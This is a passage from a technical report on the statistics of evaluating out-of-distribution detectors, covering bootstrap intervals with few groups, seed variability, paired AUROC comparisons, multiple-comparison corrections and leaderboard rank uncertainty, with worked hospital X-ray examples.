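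That model suits FPR@95 at a fixed threshold, where each OOD source can have its own acceptance rate, but it does not apply directly to AUROC, which is not a simple success rate.

### What if there are very few groups?

With three groups of equal size, the cluster bootstrap of an average draws the lowest group all three times in one resample out of 27, or 3.7%. Because this is more than 2.5%, the "95%" interval always runs from the lowest group's result to the highest. If each group is equally likely to fall above or below the true value, all three fall on the same side a quarter of the time, so the interval misses the true value that often.

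For larger numbers, suppose that the groups are equal in size and their results are independent and normally distributed. The percentile interval's coverage is then approximately:

| Groups | Coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 71 | 94% |

The 71 videos in *RipBench* are enough to resample for its overall results. Lu and Yan resampled nine datasets to get their interval for the gain from using test labels, so its real coverage is probably closer to 90% than 95%, though its lower end is still far above zero.

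The number of groups can overstate how many are informative. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, resampled five datasets but warns that one was so small and noisy that the number of informative datasets was closer to four. Very unequal group sizes cause a similar problem. MacKinnon and colleagues expect resampling to work well with 500 groups of between 10 and 50 items, but not when one or two groups dominate the sample. A benchmark can give every region equal weight, but it then measures performance on a typical region instead of a typical item.

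Two standard corrections widen the interval. The first multiplies the clustered variance by $G/(G-1)$, where $G$ is the number of groups. The second replaces 1.96 with the corresponding value from the t distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom, which is 2.78 for five groups. In the example with five scans, the standard error rises from 17.7 to 19.7 points, and the interval for FPR@95 runs from below zero to 95%, which is so wide that it gives almost no information about how the detector will perform on new scans.

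For AUROC, the jackknife is convenient because it needs no special formula. Leave out each group in turn, recompute the AUROC as $A_{(g)}$, and compare it with the full result $A$:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{G-1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\big(A_{(g)}-A\big)^2$$

If the ID and OOD items come from separate groups, the total variance is the sum of two variances computed this way, one from the ID groups and one from the OOD groups. MacKinnon and colleagues report that, in simulations of regression problems, the jackknife usually gives the most reliable tests of the standard errors they consider, though it is sometimes too cautious. They also recommend the wild cluster bootstrap, but it works only for regression.

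No correction can reveal what a sixth scan would look like. With five groups, the most informative report is often the list of results, here 100%, 70%, 30%, 0% and 0%. The list shows that the detector accepts everything in one scan and nothing in two others, which readers couldn't tell from the 40% average. Dumitriu and colleagues publish results for every video, and they call their figures for one camera angle "indicative only" because just five test videos used it.

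The remaining option is to limit the claim to the groups tested. If the detector scored every slice of the five scans, 40% is exactly the share it accepted in those scans, and the figure needs no interval. If it scored only a random sample of their slices, the bootstrap should keep all five scans and redraw slices within each. The resulting interval is narrow and applies only to those five scans.

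## How much do results vary between training runs and class choices?

Bootstrapping the test set, by image or by patient, shows how one trained network's score would vary on new data, but not how the score would change if the network were retrained. Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, and both depend on the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Two seeds usually give classifiers with almost the same accuracy, but their features can differ enough that an OOD detector works well on one and is useless on the other.

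### Ten seeds, seven detectors

Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, measured how much results vary with the training seed and with the sample of OOD images. For the first, they trained a ResNet, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with ten seeds and ran seven detectors on each network. For the second, they kept one network and drew 10,000 of about 72,000 OOD images at random, 100 times. The OOD data were SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The table shows AUROCs for five of the detectors, in percentage points. Maximum logit is like MSP but uses the classifier's outputs before the softmax.

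| Detector | SD over 100 redraws | SD over ten seeds | Best seed minus worst | Rank over ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 0.17 | 14.89 | 50.02 | 1st to 7th |
| LOF | 0.12 | 7.03 | 27.81 | 1st to 4th |
| Mahalanobis | 0.18 | 6.29 | 23.01 | 4th to 7th |
| Maximum logit | 0.12 | 1.51 | 4.76 | 1st to 5th |
| MSP | 0.11 | 1.09 | 3.28 | 1st to 3rd |

(The redraw figures follow the supplement. The main paper gives 0.18 for kNN, apparently because two column headings are the wrong way round.)

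For kNN, the standard deviation over seeds is nearly ninety times as large as over redraws. kNN ranked second in all 100 redraws, but its rank ranged from first to last across seeds. Its AUROC varied by 50.02 points across the ten networks and cannot exceed 100%, so it must have been below 50%, worse than guessing, on at least one of them. The classifier's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.27 points.

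One failed run could account for most of kNN's spread. Nine runs at 82% and one at 32% would give about the same mean and standard deviation. But kNN's rank varied too much for one failed run to be the whole explanation.

The choice of OOD data also matters. When CIFAR-100 replaced SVHN, the same three detectors ranked first, second and third for every seed. All three are based on the classifier's outputs.

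Szyc and colleagues also merged the CIFAR-10 training and test images, randomly re-split them ten times, and trained a network on each split. kNN's standard deviation on SVHN was 3.13 points and MSP's was 2.04, and four of the seven detectors came first at least once. It is odd that kNN's results varied so much less with new training data than with new seeds. The networks in this experiment were more accurate (94.4% compared with 92.7%), so the two experiments may differ in some other way.

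For text, they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, eight times on news stories about world affairs, sport and business, with science and technology stories as OOD data. Accuracy again hardly varied between runs. This time MSP varied most, with a standard deviation of 11.79 points, and its rank ranged from first to last. kNN's standard deviation was 5.21 points.

### Why do distances change when accuracy does not?

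Szyc and colleagues give two reasons why the distance-based detectors kNN, LOF and Mahalanobis are unstable. First, a classifier only has to separate its classes, and many arrangements of the features do that equally well. The detectors' results depend on which arrangement training produces and on where OOD images land in it, which training never controls. Second, the detectors must learn the shape of each class from little data, about 5,000 images per class in a space of some 2,000 features.

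The first part of the explanation is more convincing than the second. kNN's standard deviation against SVHN was about half as large, at 7.63 points, on a smaller network trained on CIFAR-100, even though CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*, cut the CIFAR-10 fit set to a tenth of its size. kNN's average AUROC fell only from 92.19% to 91.72%, and its standard deviation over three networks stayed just under 0.3. If scarce data were the main cause, the standard deviation should have grown. Neither part explains why MSP was the least stable detector on BERT.

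The same paper reports much more stable results for kNN on SVHN, with an AUROC of 92.67 ± 0.30 over the three CIFAR-10 classifiers that OpenOOD supplies. Extreme instability is therefore not a general property of kNN, and the instability that Szyc and colleagues found probably has something to do with how they built and trained their networks. However, three runs are weak evidence against occasional failures, because if one seed in ten fails, three runs will include no failure 73% of the time.

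The choice of fit images adds some variation even when the network stays the same. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, redrew the fit set 200 times and recorded how much each input's score moved. For a detector that measures distance to the nearest class mean, the main part of that movement is

$$\text{SD of the score} \approx \frac{\sigma_u}{\sqrt{n_c}}$$

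where $n_c$ is the number of fit images in the nearest class and $\sigma_u$ is the spread of that class in the direction of the input. With 5,000 images the score moves by about 1.4% of the spread, and with 80 images by about 11%. Lee and Kang confirmed the role of $n_c$ on pictures of skin lesions, where classes ranged from 80 to 4,693 images. A hospital should therefore expect less certain scores for patients whose scans resemble a rare condition.

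### Does pretraining remove the problem?

Many recent detectors take their features from a large, frozen pretrained network. A Mahalanobis or kNN detector then gives the same score every time, because nothing random remains. The standard deviation across repeated runs is therefore zero, but this doesn't show that a second pretraining run would give similar features.

Where researchers do train something on top, the amount of variation between seeds differs widely. *TRACE* (2026), which detects unsafe text, retrained its detector on a fixed representation with three seeds. In the settings with Qwen3-8B, the AUROC had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. The paper notes that this is not the variation of the full pipeline. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) fine-tuned four pretrained chest X-ray networks as classifiers. Over three seeds, the standard deviation of their AUROC ranged from 0.1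 points or less to 1.4. The least stable network scored 61.6% on the first seed and averaged 57.9% on the three others.

Results can vary much more between runs when a network is adapted with very few examples. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) did this for object detection, and the standard deviation over three seeds averaged 28% of the score. On one dataset, the same method scored 24.1, 11.0 and 13.2 with the three seeds.

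Two papers from 2026 report how much OOD detection itself varies between seeds. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) trained the classifier and a Mahalanobis-based detector from scratch with five seeds, and the average AUROC ranged from 92.1% to 94.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. *DUO* (2026), a detector built on an image-generating model, had a standard deviation over five seeds of 0.04 points with celebrity photographs as ID data and 1.72 points with CIFAR-100. Variation of about one point therefore seems more typical than fifteen, although BERT shows that pretraining doesn't guarantee small variation. No experiment seems to have repeated the pretraining of a large network and measured OOD detection each time, presumably because of the cost.

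Larger networks may make the choice of detector less important. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compares a Mahalanobis detector with a more elaborate one, ReSCOPED, on three sizes of DINOv3, a frozen image network. With 200 ImageNet classes as ID data and near-OOD test sets, Mahalanobis led by 9.3 points on the smallest network, trailed by 3.7 on the middle one and led by 0.5 on the largest. The experiment used a single released network of each size, so it does not measure variation between training runs, but ordinary variation could reverse the half-point lead.

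### Choosing the classes at random

Creating a benchmark's OOD data by leaving out some classes adds another random choice, which is the set of classes to keep as ID. There are 210 ways to pick six ID classes from ten, and about $5 \times 10^{290}$ ways to pick 600 from the 1,000 in ImageNet. Researchers have usually tried three to five of these splits and averaged the results.

Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, checked whether five is enough. They ran 1,000 simulations on each of several colour-image datasets, choosing the classes and training a new network every time. They compared five methods, all of which work with an ordinary classifier:

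- MSP, the baseline.
- Temperature scaling, which divides the raw outputs by a constant before the softmax.
- ODIN, which adds a small change to the image that affects ID and OOD confidence differently.
- OpenMax, which gives the classifier an extra class called "other".
- Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions while switching off random parts of the network.

To imitate a published comparison, they drew five of each method's 1,000 results, averaged them and recorded which method had the highest average, repeating this 10,000 times. ODIN usually had the best chance of winning, but temperature scaling and OpenMax had a substantial chance on every dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, with average precision as the metric, every method, including the MSP baseline, won more than 15% of the time, so none can have won more than 40% of the time.

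Some of that luck was probably avoidable. Kirchheim and colleagues seem to have drawn the five results separately for each method, so one method could get easier classes than another. Testing every method on the same class choices would remove this advantage.

They also counted how many simulations it took before a statistical test found a significant difference between two methods. The five methods form ten pairs on each dataset, but five or fewer simulations were enough for only six pairs across all datasets. Even that count may be too high if they tested after each new simulation and stopped at the first significant result, because repeated testing makes a false positive more likely. For some other pairs, 1,000 simulations were not enough, which may mean that the two methods are about equally good.

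On five fixed class choices from a set of handwritten digits, with 100 seeds each, MSP's AUROC varied both between choices and between seeds for the same choice. Running more seeds on one class choice therefore cannot replace trying more choices.

### Cross-validating ID items and OOD classes

Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025), in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, propose a planned rotation in place of random repeats. DCV stands for dual cross-validation, because it treats ID and OOD data differently:

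1. Divide the ID items into $K$ folds with the same mix of classes in each.
2. Divide the OOD classes into $K$ groups, keeping all the items of a class together.
3. Train on all the ID folds except one. If the detector learns from OOD examples, give it all the OOD groups except one.
4. Test on the ID fold and the OOD group left out.
5. Repeat until every fold and group has served as test data, then average.

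With CIFAR-10 as ID data, CIFAR-100 as OOD data and five folds, each round tests on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images and 20 of the CIFAR-100 classes. Step 2 prevents a detector from training on a class that it must later flag as new. When the ID and OOD classes come from one hierarchical dataset, the method takes OOD classes from every branch, so a detector trained on spaniels and labradors has to reject huskies as well as birds.

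To check the method, they fine-tuned a pretrained image network under 100 random splits and used the results as a reference. They then ran the rotation ten times to see whether it showed the same significant differences among eight detectors. On one metric, equivalent to one minus FPR@95, the reference showed significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of detectors. Across the ten runs, the rotation reproduced 187 of the 190 expected differences. For the other nine pairs, it showed a significant difference in 18 of 90 cases. Two pairs account for 15 of those 18, and both narrowly missed significance in the reference (p = 0.059 and 0.074). On AUROC, the rotation reproduced 92% of the reference's significant differences and showed a significant difference in 9% of the other cases.

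This is good agreement for much less computing, but the reference used the same datasets and pretrained weights, so this comparison doesn't test how well the results carry over to other datasets or weights. Step 1 also splits the ID items at random, so a benchmark with many scans per patient would have to change this step to keep each patient's scans in one fold.

The folds are not independent, because with five folds any two training sets share three-quarters of their ID items. If the results of any two folds have correlation $\rho$ and each result has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average over $K$ folds is $\sigma^2/K$ times the design effect, $1+(K-1)\rho$. The correlation also makes the fold results more alike, so their sample variance is about $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. With $K = 5$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the true variance of the average is $0.6\sigma^2$, but the usual estimate, the sample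 variance divided by $K$, is about $0.1\sigma^2$. The resulting standard error is too small by a factor of about 2.4. Because $\rho$ cannot be estimated from one set of folds, it is safer to report the spread of the fold results than to turn them into a confidence interval.

### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Papers that repeat training usually print a figure after a ± sign, and it can mean three different things. For runs with AUROCs $A_1,\dots,A_n$ and average $\bar{A}$,

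$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(A_i-\bar{A})^2} \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad \text{95\% interval} = \bar{A} \pm t_{n-1}\,\text{SE}$$

The standard deviation $s$ measures how much results differ between runs, and it does not shrink with more runs. The standard error measures how far the average of these runs is likely to be from the average over all seeds. The half-width of the interval is the standard error times a value from the t distribution, which is large when $n$ is small because a few runs give a poor estimate of $s$.

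OpenOOD reports a near-OOD AUROC of 84.20 ± 2.40 for the Mahalanobis detector, where 84.20 is the mean over three CIFAR-10 classifiers and 2.40 is the standard deviation. The standard error is 2.40/√3 = 1.39. For three runs, the $t$ value for a 95% confidence interval is 4.30, so the interval is 84.20 ± 5.96, or 78.2 to 90.2. A reader who mistook ± 2.40 for that interval would think the result was two and a half times as precise as it is. If 1.96, the value for a normal distribution, were used instead of 4.30, the interval would contain the true average only 81% of the time.

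| Runs | $t$ | Half-width of the interval, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 8.98 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47 |

The interval is half as wide with five runs as with three. Some software divides by $n$ instead of $n-1$ when it calculates $s$, which makes $s$ 18% smaller for three runs, so papers should state which divisor they used.

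A hospital that will train only one network cares more about the result of that run than about the average. The range for a single future run is $\bar{A} \pm t_{n-1}\,s\sqrt{1+1/n}$, or 72 to 96 for the same detector. All of these ranges assume that results are roughly normally distributed. If one seed in ten fails completely, the results are not normally distributed, and a list of every run's result is more useful.

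The gap between the best and worst run is a poor measure of variation because its expected size grows with the number of runs, from about 1.7 standard deviations for three runs to 3.1 for ten. *Variable-Granularity Tokenization for High-Resolution Object Detection* (2026) rejects the widest observed range as a measure of noise for a similar reason: repeating more of its experiments would have raised the threshold its own results had to meet.

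Wide intervals can't show that two methods are equal, either. In *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026), two versions of an image classifier differed by 0.10 points on average over three seeds, with an interval from −0.62 to 0.82. The paper rightly says that this does not establish that the two versions perform equally well.

### Combining training runs and test items

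An interval from seeds alone treats the test images as fixed, and an interval from test images alone treats the network as fixed. A claim about new networks and new images needs both sources of variation. If every one of $R$ networks scores the same test items, then approximately

$$\text{SE}^2_{\text{total}} = \frac{s^2_{\text{runs}}}{R} + \text{SE}^2_{\text{items}}$$

where $\text{SE}_{\text{items}}$ comes from redrawing the test items and averaging the AUROC over the $R$ networks. Extra networks shrink the first term but leave most of the second, because they all share the same test items.

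The two-level bootstrap estimates the total directly:

1. Save every network's score for every test item.
2. Draw $R$ networks from the $R$ available, with replacement.
3. Draw the ID and OOD test items with replacement, using whole patients or regions if the items come in groups. Use this one draw for all the networks from step 2.
4. Compute each drawn network's AUROC on the drawn items, then average the AUROCs.
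5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

As when rotating regions, step 4 averages AUROCs instead of pooling scores. If step 3 drew items separately for each network, the item noise would average out and the interval would be too narrow. For FPR@95, each network needs its own new threshold in every round.

Suppose the hospital trains five networks whose AUROCs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the test patients contribute a standard error of 1.6. The total standard error is $\sqrt{1.5^2/5 + 1.6^2}$ = 1.73 points. Training ten networks instead of five would reduce it to 1.67, while doubling the number of patients would reduce it to 1.32. For kNN in the experiment of Szyc and colleagues, the seeds contributed more error than the test images. The standard error from ten seeds was 4.7 points, and adding more test images of house numbers would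 not have reduced it.

The bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow when there are only three networks or only three groups of test items. In these cases, calculating the two terms of the formula separately and multiplying their total by a t value is better. The cautious choice is 4.30, the value for two degrees of freedom, but it makes the interval far too wide if nearly all the noise comes from the test items.

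The runs must also be independent at the level the claim is about. Canevaro and colleagues trained their detector from five seeds on each of three classifiers, which gave fifteen results but only three independently trained classifiers. Results varied more between classifiers than between detector seeds. A bootstrap for this design first draws classifiers, then detector seeds within each. If a benchmark also varies the choice of classes, it should draw class choices first and training runs within them.

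### What if there is only one checkpoint?

OpenOOD's main ImageNet-1K results use one pretrained classifier, and few research groups can afford to train many more. One cannot estimate the variation between training runs from a single run. Standard deviations from CIFAR-10 are not a usable substitute, since they range from 0.30 to 14.89 for kNN on SVHN alone.

A developer can still vary everything after the checkpoint by redrawing the fit set, retraining any part of the detector that needs training, and redrawing the test items. The resulting interval covers only the variation from those sources.

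*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 public ResNet-50 checkpoints, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. The interaction between network and detector explained 21% of the variance in AUROC, more than the choice of network or the choice of detector did alone. Even the best detector overall had an average rank of 5.15. Several detectors performed best or nearly best on the standard ResNet-50, which their developers had probably used to design them. Because the 56 networks differ in training method, the spread in their results is not an estimate of seed variation, but it shows that generalising from one network is risky.

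The remaining claim is only that this detector, on these published weights, has this AUROC on data like the test data. That is enough for a hospital that will install those weights and never retrain them. If the hospital later fine-tunes the network on its own X-rays, it will need to test the detector again on the new network.

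## When does the evidence show that one detector beats another?

Two detectors usually score the same test images, so if the test set happens to contain many easy ones, both AUROCs rise and the gap between them changes much less than either score does. A comparison should therefore report a confidence interval for the difference between the two AUROCs.

Suppose the hospital tests two detectors on the same 200 ID and 200 OOD X-rays. Detector C has an AUROC of 0.92, detector D has 0.89, and each has a standard error of 0.016. The separate 95% intervals are 0.889 to 0.951 and 0.859 to 0.921. They overlap, and it is tempting to conclude that the test cannot separate the detectors. But the standard error of the difference, in a formula that Miller recommends for comparing language models, is

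$$\text{SE}_{C-D} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_C^2 + \text{SE}_D^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_C\,\text{SE}_D}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two AUROCs over repeated test sets. The difference is 0.03 in every row below:

| Correlation | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.023 | −0.014 to 0.074 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | −0.001 to 0.061 |
| 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.010 to 0.050 |

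With a correlation of 0.8, the interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.05 and excludes zero, so C is better on X-rays like these. A reader can't work this out from the two separate intervals alone, because those intervals don't include the correlation.

In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) test a detector that combines three signals from an image classifier. Its closest rival, GEN, uses the entropy of the class probabilities. The OOD data were images that ten kinds of attack had altered to fool the classifier. On one network, TriScore's average AUROC was 65.90% (65.61 to 66.18) and GEN's was 65.46% (65.19 to 65.76). These intervals overlap, but the interval for the 0.44-point difference, 0.07 to 0.82, excludes zero.

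The widths imply a correlation of only about 0.1, so pairing hardly helped. Requiring the intervals not to overlap is too strict a test, even for independent scores. If two independent scores have equal standard errors, their intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by 3.9 standard errors, but the interval for their difference excludes zero once they differ by 2.8.

It is safe to infer a difference between two detectors when their symmetric intervals don't overlap. The standard error of the difference is never larger than the sum of the two separate standard errors, so the interval for the difference excludes zero whatever the correlation between the two estimates.

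### Computing the interval

The paired bootstrap extends the stratified bootstrap to two detectors:

1. Save both detectors' scores for every test item.
2. Draw ID items with replacement, then draw OOD items separately in the same way.
3. Compute both AUROCs on the drawn items and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences.

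Drawing separate items for each detector in step 2 loses the correlation between their results and usually makes the interval too wide. If the claim covers retrained networks, each round should also redraw the training runs, and two detectors that share a network should use the same redrawn runs.

The paired DeLong test needs no redrawing. For each OOD item $j$, let $d_j$ be the share of ID items that it outscores under the first detector minus the same share under the second. For each ID item $i$, let $e_i$ be the corresponding difference in the share of OOD items that outscore it. With $m$ OOD items, $n$ ID items and sample variances $S_d^2$ and $S_e^2$,

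$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{S_d^2}{m} + \frac{S_e^2}{n}}$$

Dividing the difference in AUROC by this standard error gives a z-score, and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Detectors A and B from the start of this report have AUROCs of 0.895 and 0.825 on twenty ID and five OOD images. If both detectors' OOD scores are listed in the same image order, the five values of $d_j$ are 0.45, −0.1, 0, 0 and 0, with a variance of 0.047. The variance of the $e_i$ is 0.017. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.047/5 + 0.017/20}$ = 0.10, so the interval for the difference of 0.07 runs from −0.13 to 0.27. Almost all the uncertainty comes from a single OOD image, which B misses much more badly than A does.

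Both methods treat the trained detectors as fixed and assume that all the items, ID and OOD, are independent of one another. They allow the two detectors' scores to be correlated. If items come in groups, the bootstrap should resample whole groups, and the DeLong calculation should sum the differences within each group before squaring. Gursoy and Mansard drew new images separately for each of the ten attacks. They should have used one draw of photographs for all ten if the attacks altered the same photographs.

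DeLong's test also has an unpaired version for AUROCs from different data, and the two are easy to confuse. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) compared skin-cancer models in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*. They correctly explain that the paired version is for two models on the same data, but they report using the unpaired version to compare models on the same patients and the paired version to compare one model's results on different groups of patients. This may be a slip in the text, since the paired test cannot run on two different sets of people.

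A paired comparison also requires both detectors to be scored on the same test items. *Pinocchio* (2026), which estimates how likely a language model's answers are to be right, applied DeLong's test only to methods that had scored all 1,953 test examples, and left out two baselines that had scored only 1,376 of them.

### Picking the winner from a crowd

The top entry on a leaderboard is likely to be both good and lucky, like a checkpoint chosen on test labels. If $K$ detectors are equally good, their AUROCs have the same standard error, and every pair has correlation $r$, the highest measured AUROC exceeds the true value on average by

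$$c_K\,\text{SE}\,\sqrt{1-r}$$

where $c_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent standard normal values. It is 1.16 for five detectors and 1.74 for fifteen. With a standard error of 0.016 and a correlation of 0.8, the best of fifteen gains 1.2 points of AUROC by luck, compared with 2.8 points if the detectors' errors were independent.

A confidence interval for one difference does not account for comparing many detectors with the same baseline. If fifteen detectors are all exactly as good as an established baseline, the chance that at least one will appear significantly better is about 18%, compared with 2.5% for a single detector chosen in advance.

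The cleanest remedy is to pick the winner on one part of the test data, the selection set, and report its score on the rest. Halving the hospital's test set raises each standard error from 0.016 to 0.023. No patient must appear in both halves, and the two halves should use different OOD datasets. If both contain textures, a detector that happens to suit textures keeps its advantage in the second half, and the developer cannot tell that the advantage depends on textures.

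Developers who cannot spare the data can correct for the number of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by that number. If C came first among fifteen detectors and its developer compares it with the other fourteen, the multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.96 to 2.91, and the interval for C minus D widens to 0.0005 to 0.059, which barely excludes zero. If nobody named C in advance, the correction has to cover all 105 pairs, and the interval then includes zero.

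Holm's method is less strict than Bonferroni's and limits the chance of any false positive equally well. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/K, the next with 0.05/(K−1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2, only the smallest is significant under Bonferroni, because the limit is 0.0125 throughout. Under Holm, 0.015 is also significant because it is below 0.05/3.

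Papers often don't correct for multiple comparisons. *B-CARE* (2026) presents a method for ranking a language model's likely errors and uses a paired bootstrap to compare its AUROC with those of 13 baselines in 12 settings. Without any correction, it reports 122 significant wins, 11 significant losses and 23 unclear results. If all the methods were equally good, about eight of the 156 comparisons would be significant by chance, four in each direction. Chance therefore can't account for the 122 wins as a whole, though it could account for any one of them. A Bonferroni correction for 156 comparisons would need more than the 10,000 resamples used, because it leaves only 0.016% in each tail, which is fewer than two resamples.

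### Intervals for ranks

A leaderboard ranks detectors, so it should give an interval for each detector's rank. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, test every pair of models, correct for multiple comparisons with Holm's method, and count how many models are significantly better or worse than each one. If two of ten detectors are significantly better than detector E and four are significantly worse, E's interval runs from third to sixth.

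The strength of the correction depends on the claim. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) distinguishes an interval for one model's rank, which involves only the comparisons with that model, from a set of intervals that are all correct at once. A claim about whichever detector came top needs the stricter set, because that detector was selected using the data.

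Bootstrapping the ranks directly fails when detectors are tied, though it looks simpler. If three detectors are truly equal, each one's interval has to include all three positions. The bootstrap resamples data in which the three are already ordered by chance, and it tends to repeat that order. In simulations for *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) found that bootstrap intervals covered the true ranks 98% of the time without ties but only 66% with them. Their own method covered the true ranks at least 98% of the time in both cases.

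Checking results repeatedly causes further errors. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulates a leaderboard of six equally accurate models that someone checks 200 times as results come in. Intervals designed for a single check, with a nominal error rate of 5%, were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs. The paper proposes wider intervals that stay valid however often someone checks.

### Is the benchmark large enough?

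Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, asks how many test items a comparison would need to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap $\delta$ at the 5% level. The gap must be 2.80 standard errors, which is 1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for the 80% chance. The benchmark's actual size divided by the required size is

$$q = \left(\frac{\delta}{2.80\,\text{SE}}\right)^2$$

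A benchmark can resolve the gap between two detectors if $q$ is at least 1. For detectors C and D, $q$ is 1.12, so about 180 X-rays of each kind would have been enough. Without the correlation, $q$ would be 0.22, and the hospital would have needed about 890 of each kind.

Kotawala applied this to the accuracy of language models. On one test with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were unresolved. Treating the test's 14 subjects as groups raised the count to six. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart. Resolving that gap seemed to take only 432 questions, but the number rose to 13,621 after grouping by subject, because most of the gap came from a few subjects.

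On a different test, two models were 0.46 points apart with p = 0.049, which many papers would report as a win. Its $q$ was about one half, meaning that if the true gap is exactly 0.46 points, a new test of the same size would find a significant difference only about half the time. A low $q$ does not show that the models are equal, and when $\delta$ is the observed gap, $q$ contains the same information as the p-value. It is more useful for planning a test, when the designer fixes $\delta$ in advance.

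The same calculation applies to OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K leaderboard, where second, third and fourth place scored 80.09, 79.94 and 79.81. The near-OOD score averages two datasets, of 5,879 and 49,000 images, against roughly 50,000 ID images. Hanley and McNeil's shortcut gives this average a standard error of about 0.20 points. If two entries have a correlation of 0.8, the smallest gap the benchmark can resolve is 0.35 points, and at 0.95 it is still 0.18. The neighbouring entries are only 0.15 and 0.13 points apart, so a benchmark with about 100,000 images is probably too small to put these three in order, mainly because the smaller dataset counts for half the score.

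### Averages over OOD datasets

Gursoy and Mansard also tested their detector on unaltered images, with CIFAR-10 as ID data. kNN did better overall, with these AUROCs in percent:

| OOD dataset | kNN | TriScore | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 91.83 | 90.49 | 1.34 |
| Handwritten digits | 93.74 | 91.53 | 2.21 |
| Scenes | 91.61 | 89.96 | 1.65 |
| House numbers | 92.25 | 92.73 | −0.48 |
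| Textures | 93.49 | 88.02 | 5.47 |
| Average | 92.58 | 90.55 | 2.04 |

The paired bootstrap can measure the uncertainty in the 2.04-point lead. If the claim is only about these five datasets, each replicate should resample the images within each dataset, using the same draw of ID images for all five, and average the five differences. With thousands of images per dataset, the resulting interval would probably extend less than a point either way.

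If the claim is about OOD datasets in general, there are only five observations, one per dataset. Their standard deviation is 2.17 points, so the standard error is 0.97. With a t value of 2.78, the 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 4.7 points. Adding more images to each dataset would barely narrow this interval. Counting wins is no better, because if two detectors were equally good, one of them would still win on all five datasets one time in sixteen.

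Neuhof and Benjamini's July paper shows how much the choice of statistical unit matters when ranking language models on a multiple-choice test. They compared 15 models on 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated every answer as a separate unit, all the models had clearly distinct ranks. When they treated the subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the average scores stayed the same but the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth.

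Even the wide interval assumes that the datasets are a random sample from a population of OOD datasets, and they are not. Researchers choose them because they are public and share no classes with the ID data, and OpenOOD sorted its ImageNet datasets by difficulty. Nobody has a list of every input a hospital's detector might receive, and pictures of house numbers and textures are a poor sample of those inputs. An interval computed from a handful of datasets cannot cover all future OOD inputs, so a claim that one detector beats another should name the datasets.

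Even if the datasets were a random sample, we could learn little from a few of them about the next one. Its result would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the order among the existing results, so with $N$ datasets it would have a $2/(N+1)$ chance of being higher or lower than all of them. For the five above, that is one in three. Neuhof and Benjamini use this reasoning in their leaderboard paper to predict a model's rank on a new dataset. A 95% prediction interval needs at least 39 datasets, even before allowing for errors in the ranks on each one, while the CIFAR-10 benchmark in OpenOOD has six.

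### Do rankings transfer to new data?

De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested this for zero-shot detectors. These use a vision-language model such as CLIP, which can measure how well an image matches a piece of text, and flag images that match none of the ID class names well. They tested seven detectors on 17 ID datasets. The table gives FPR@95, in percent, for four of the detectors on five of the datasets, with summaries over 16 (one dataset also supplied some of the OOD images):

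| ID dataset | MaxLogit | MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 75 | 61 | 96 | 47 |
| Bird species | 2 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| Satellite images | 61 | 98 | 0 | 38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65 | 83 | 39 | 89 |
| Handwritten digits | 24 | 32 | 0 | 70 |
| Average of 16 | 51.3 | 55.8 | 34.9 | 36.5 |
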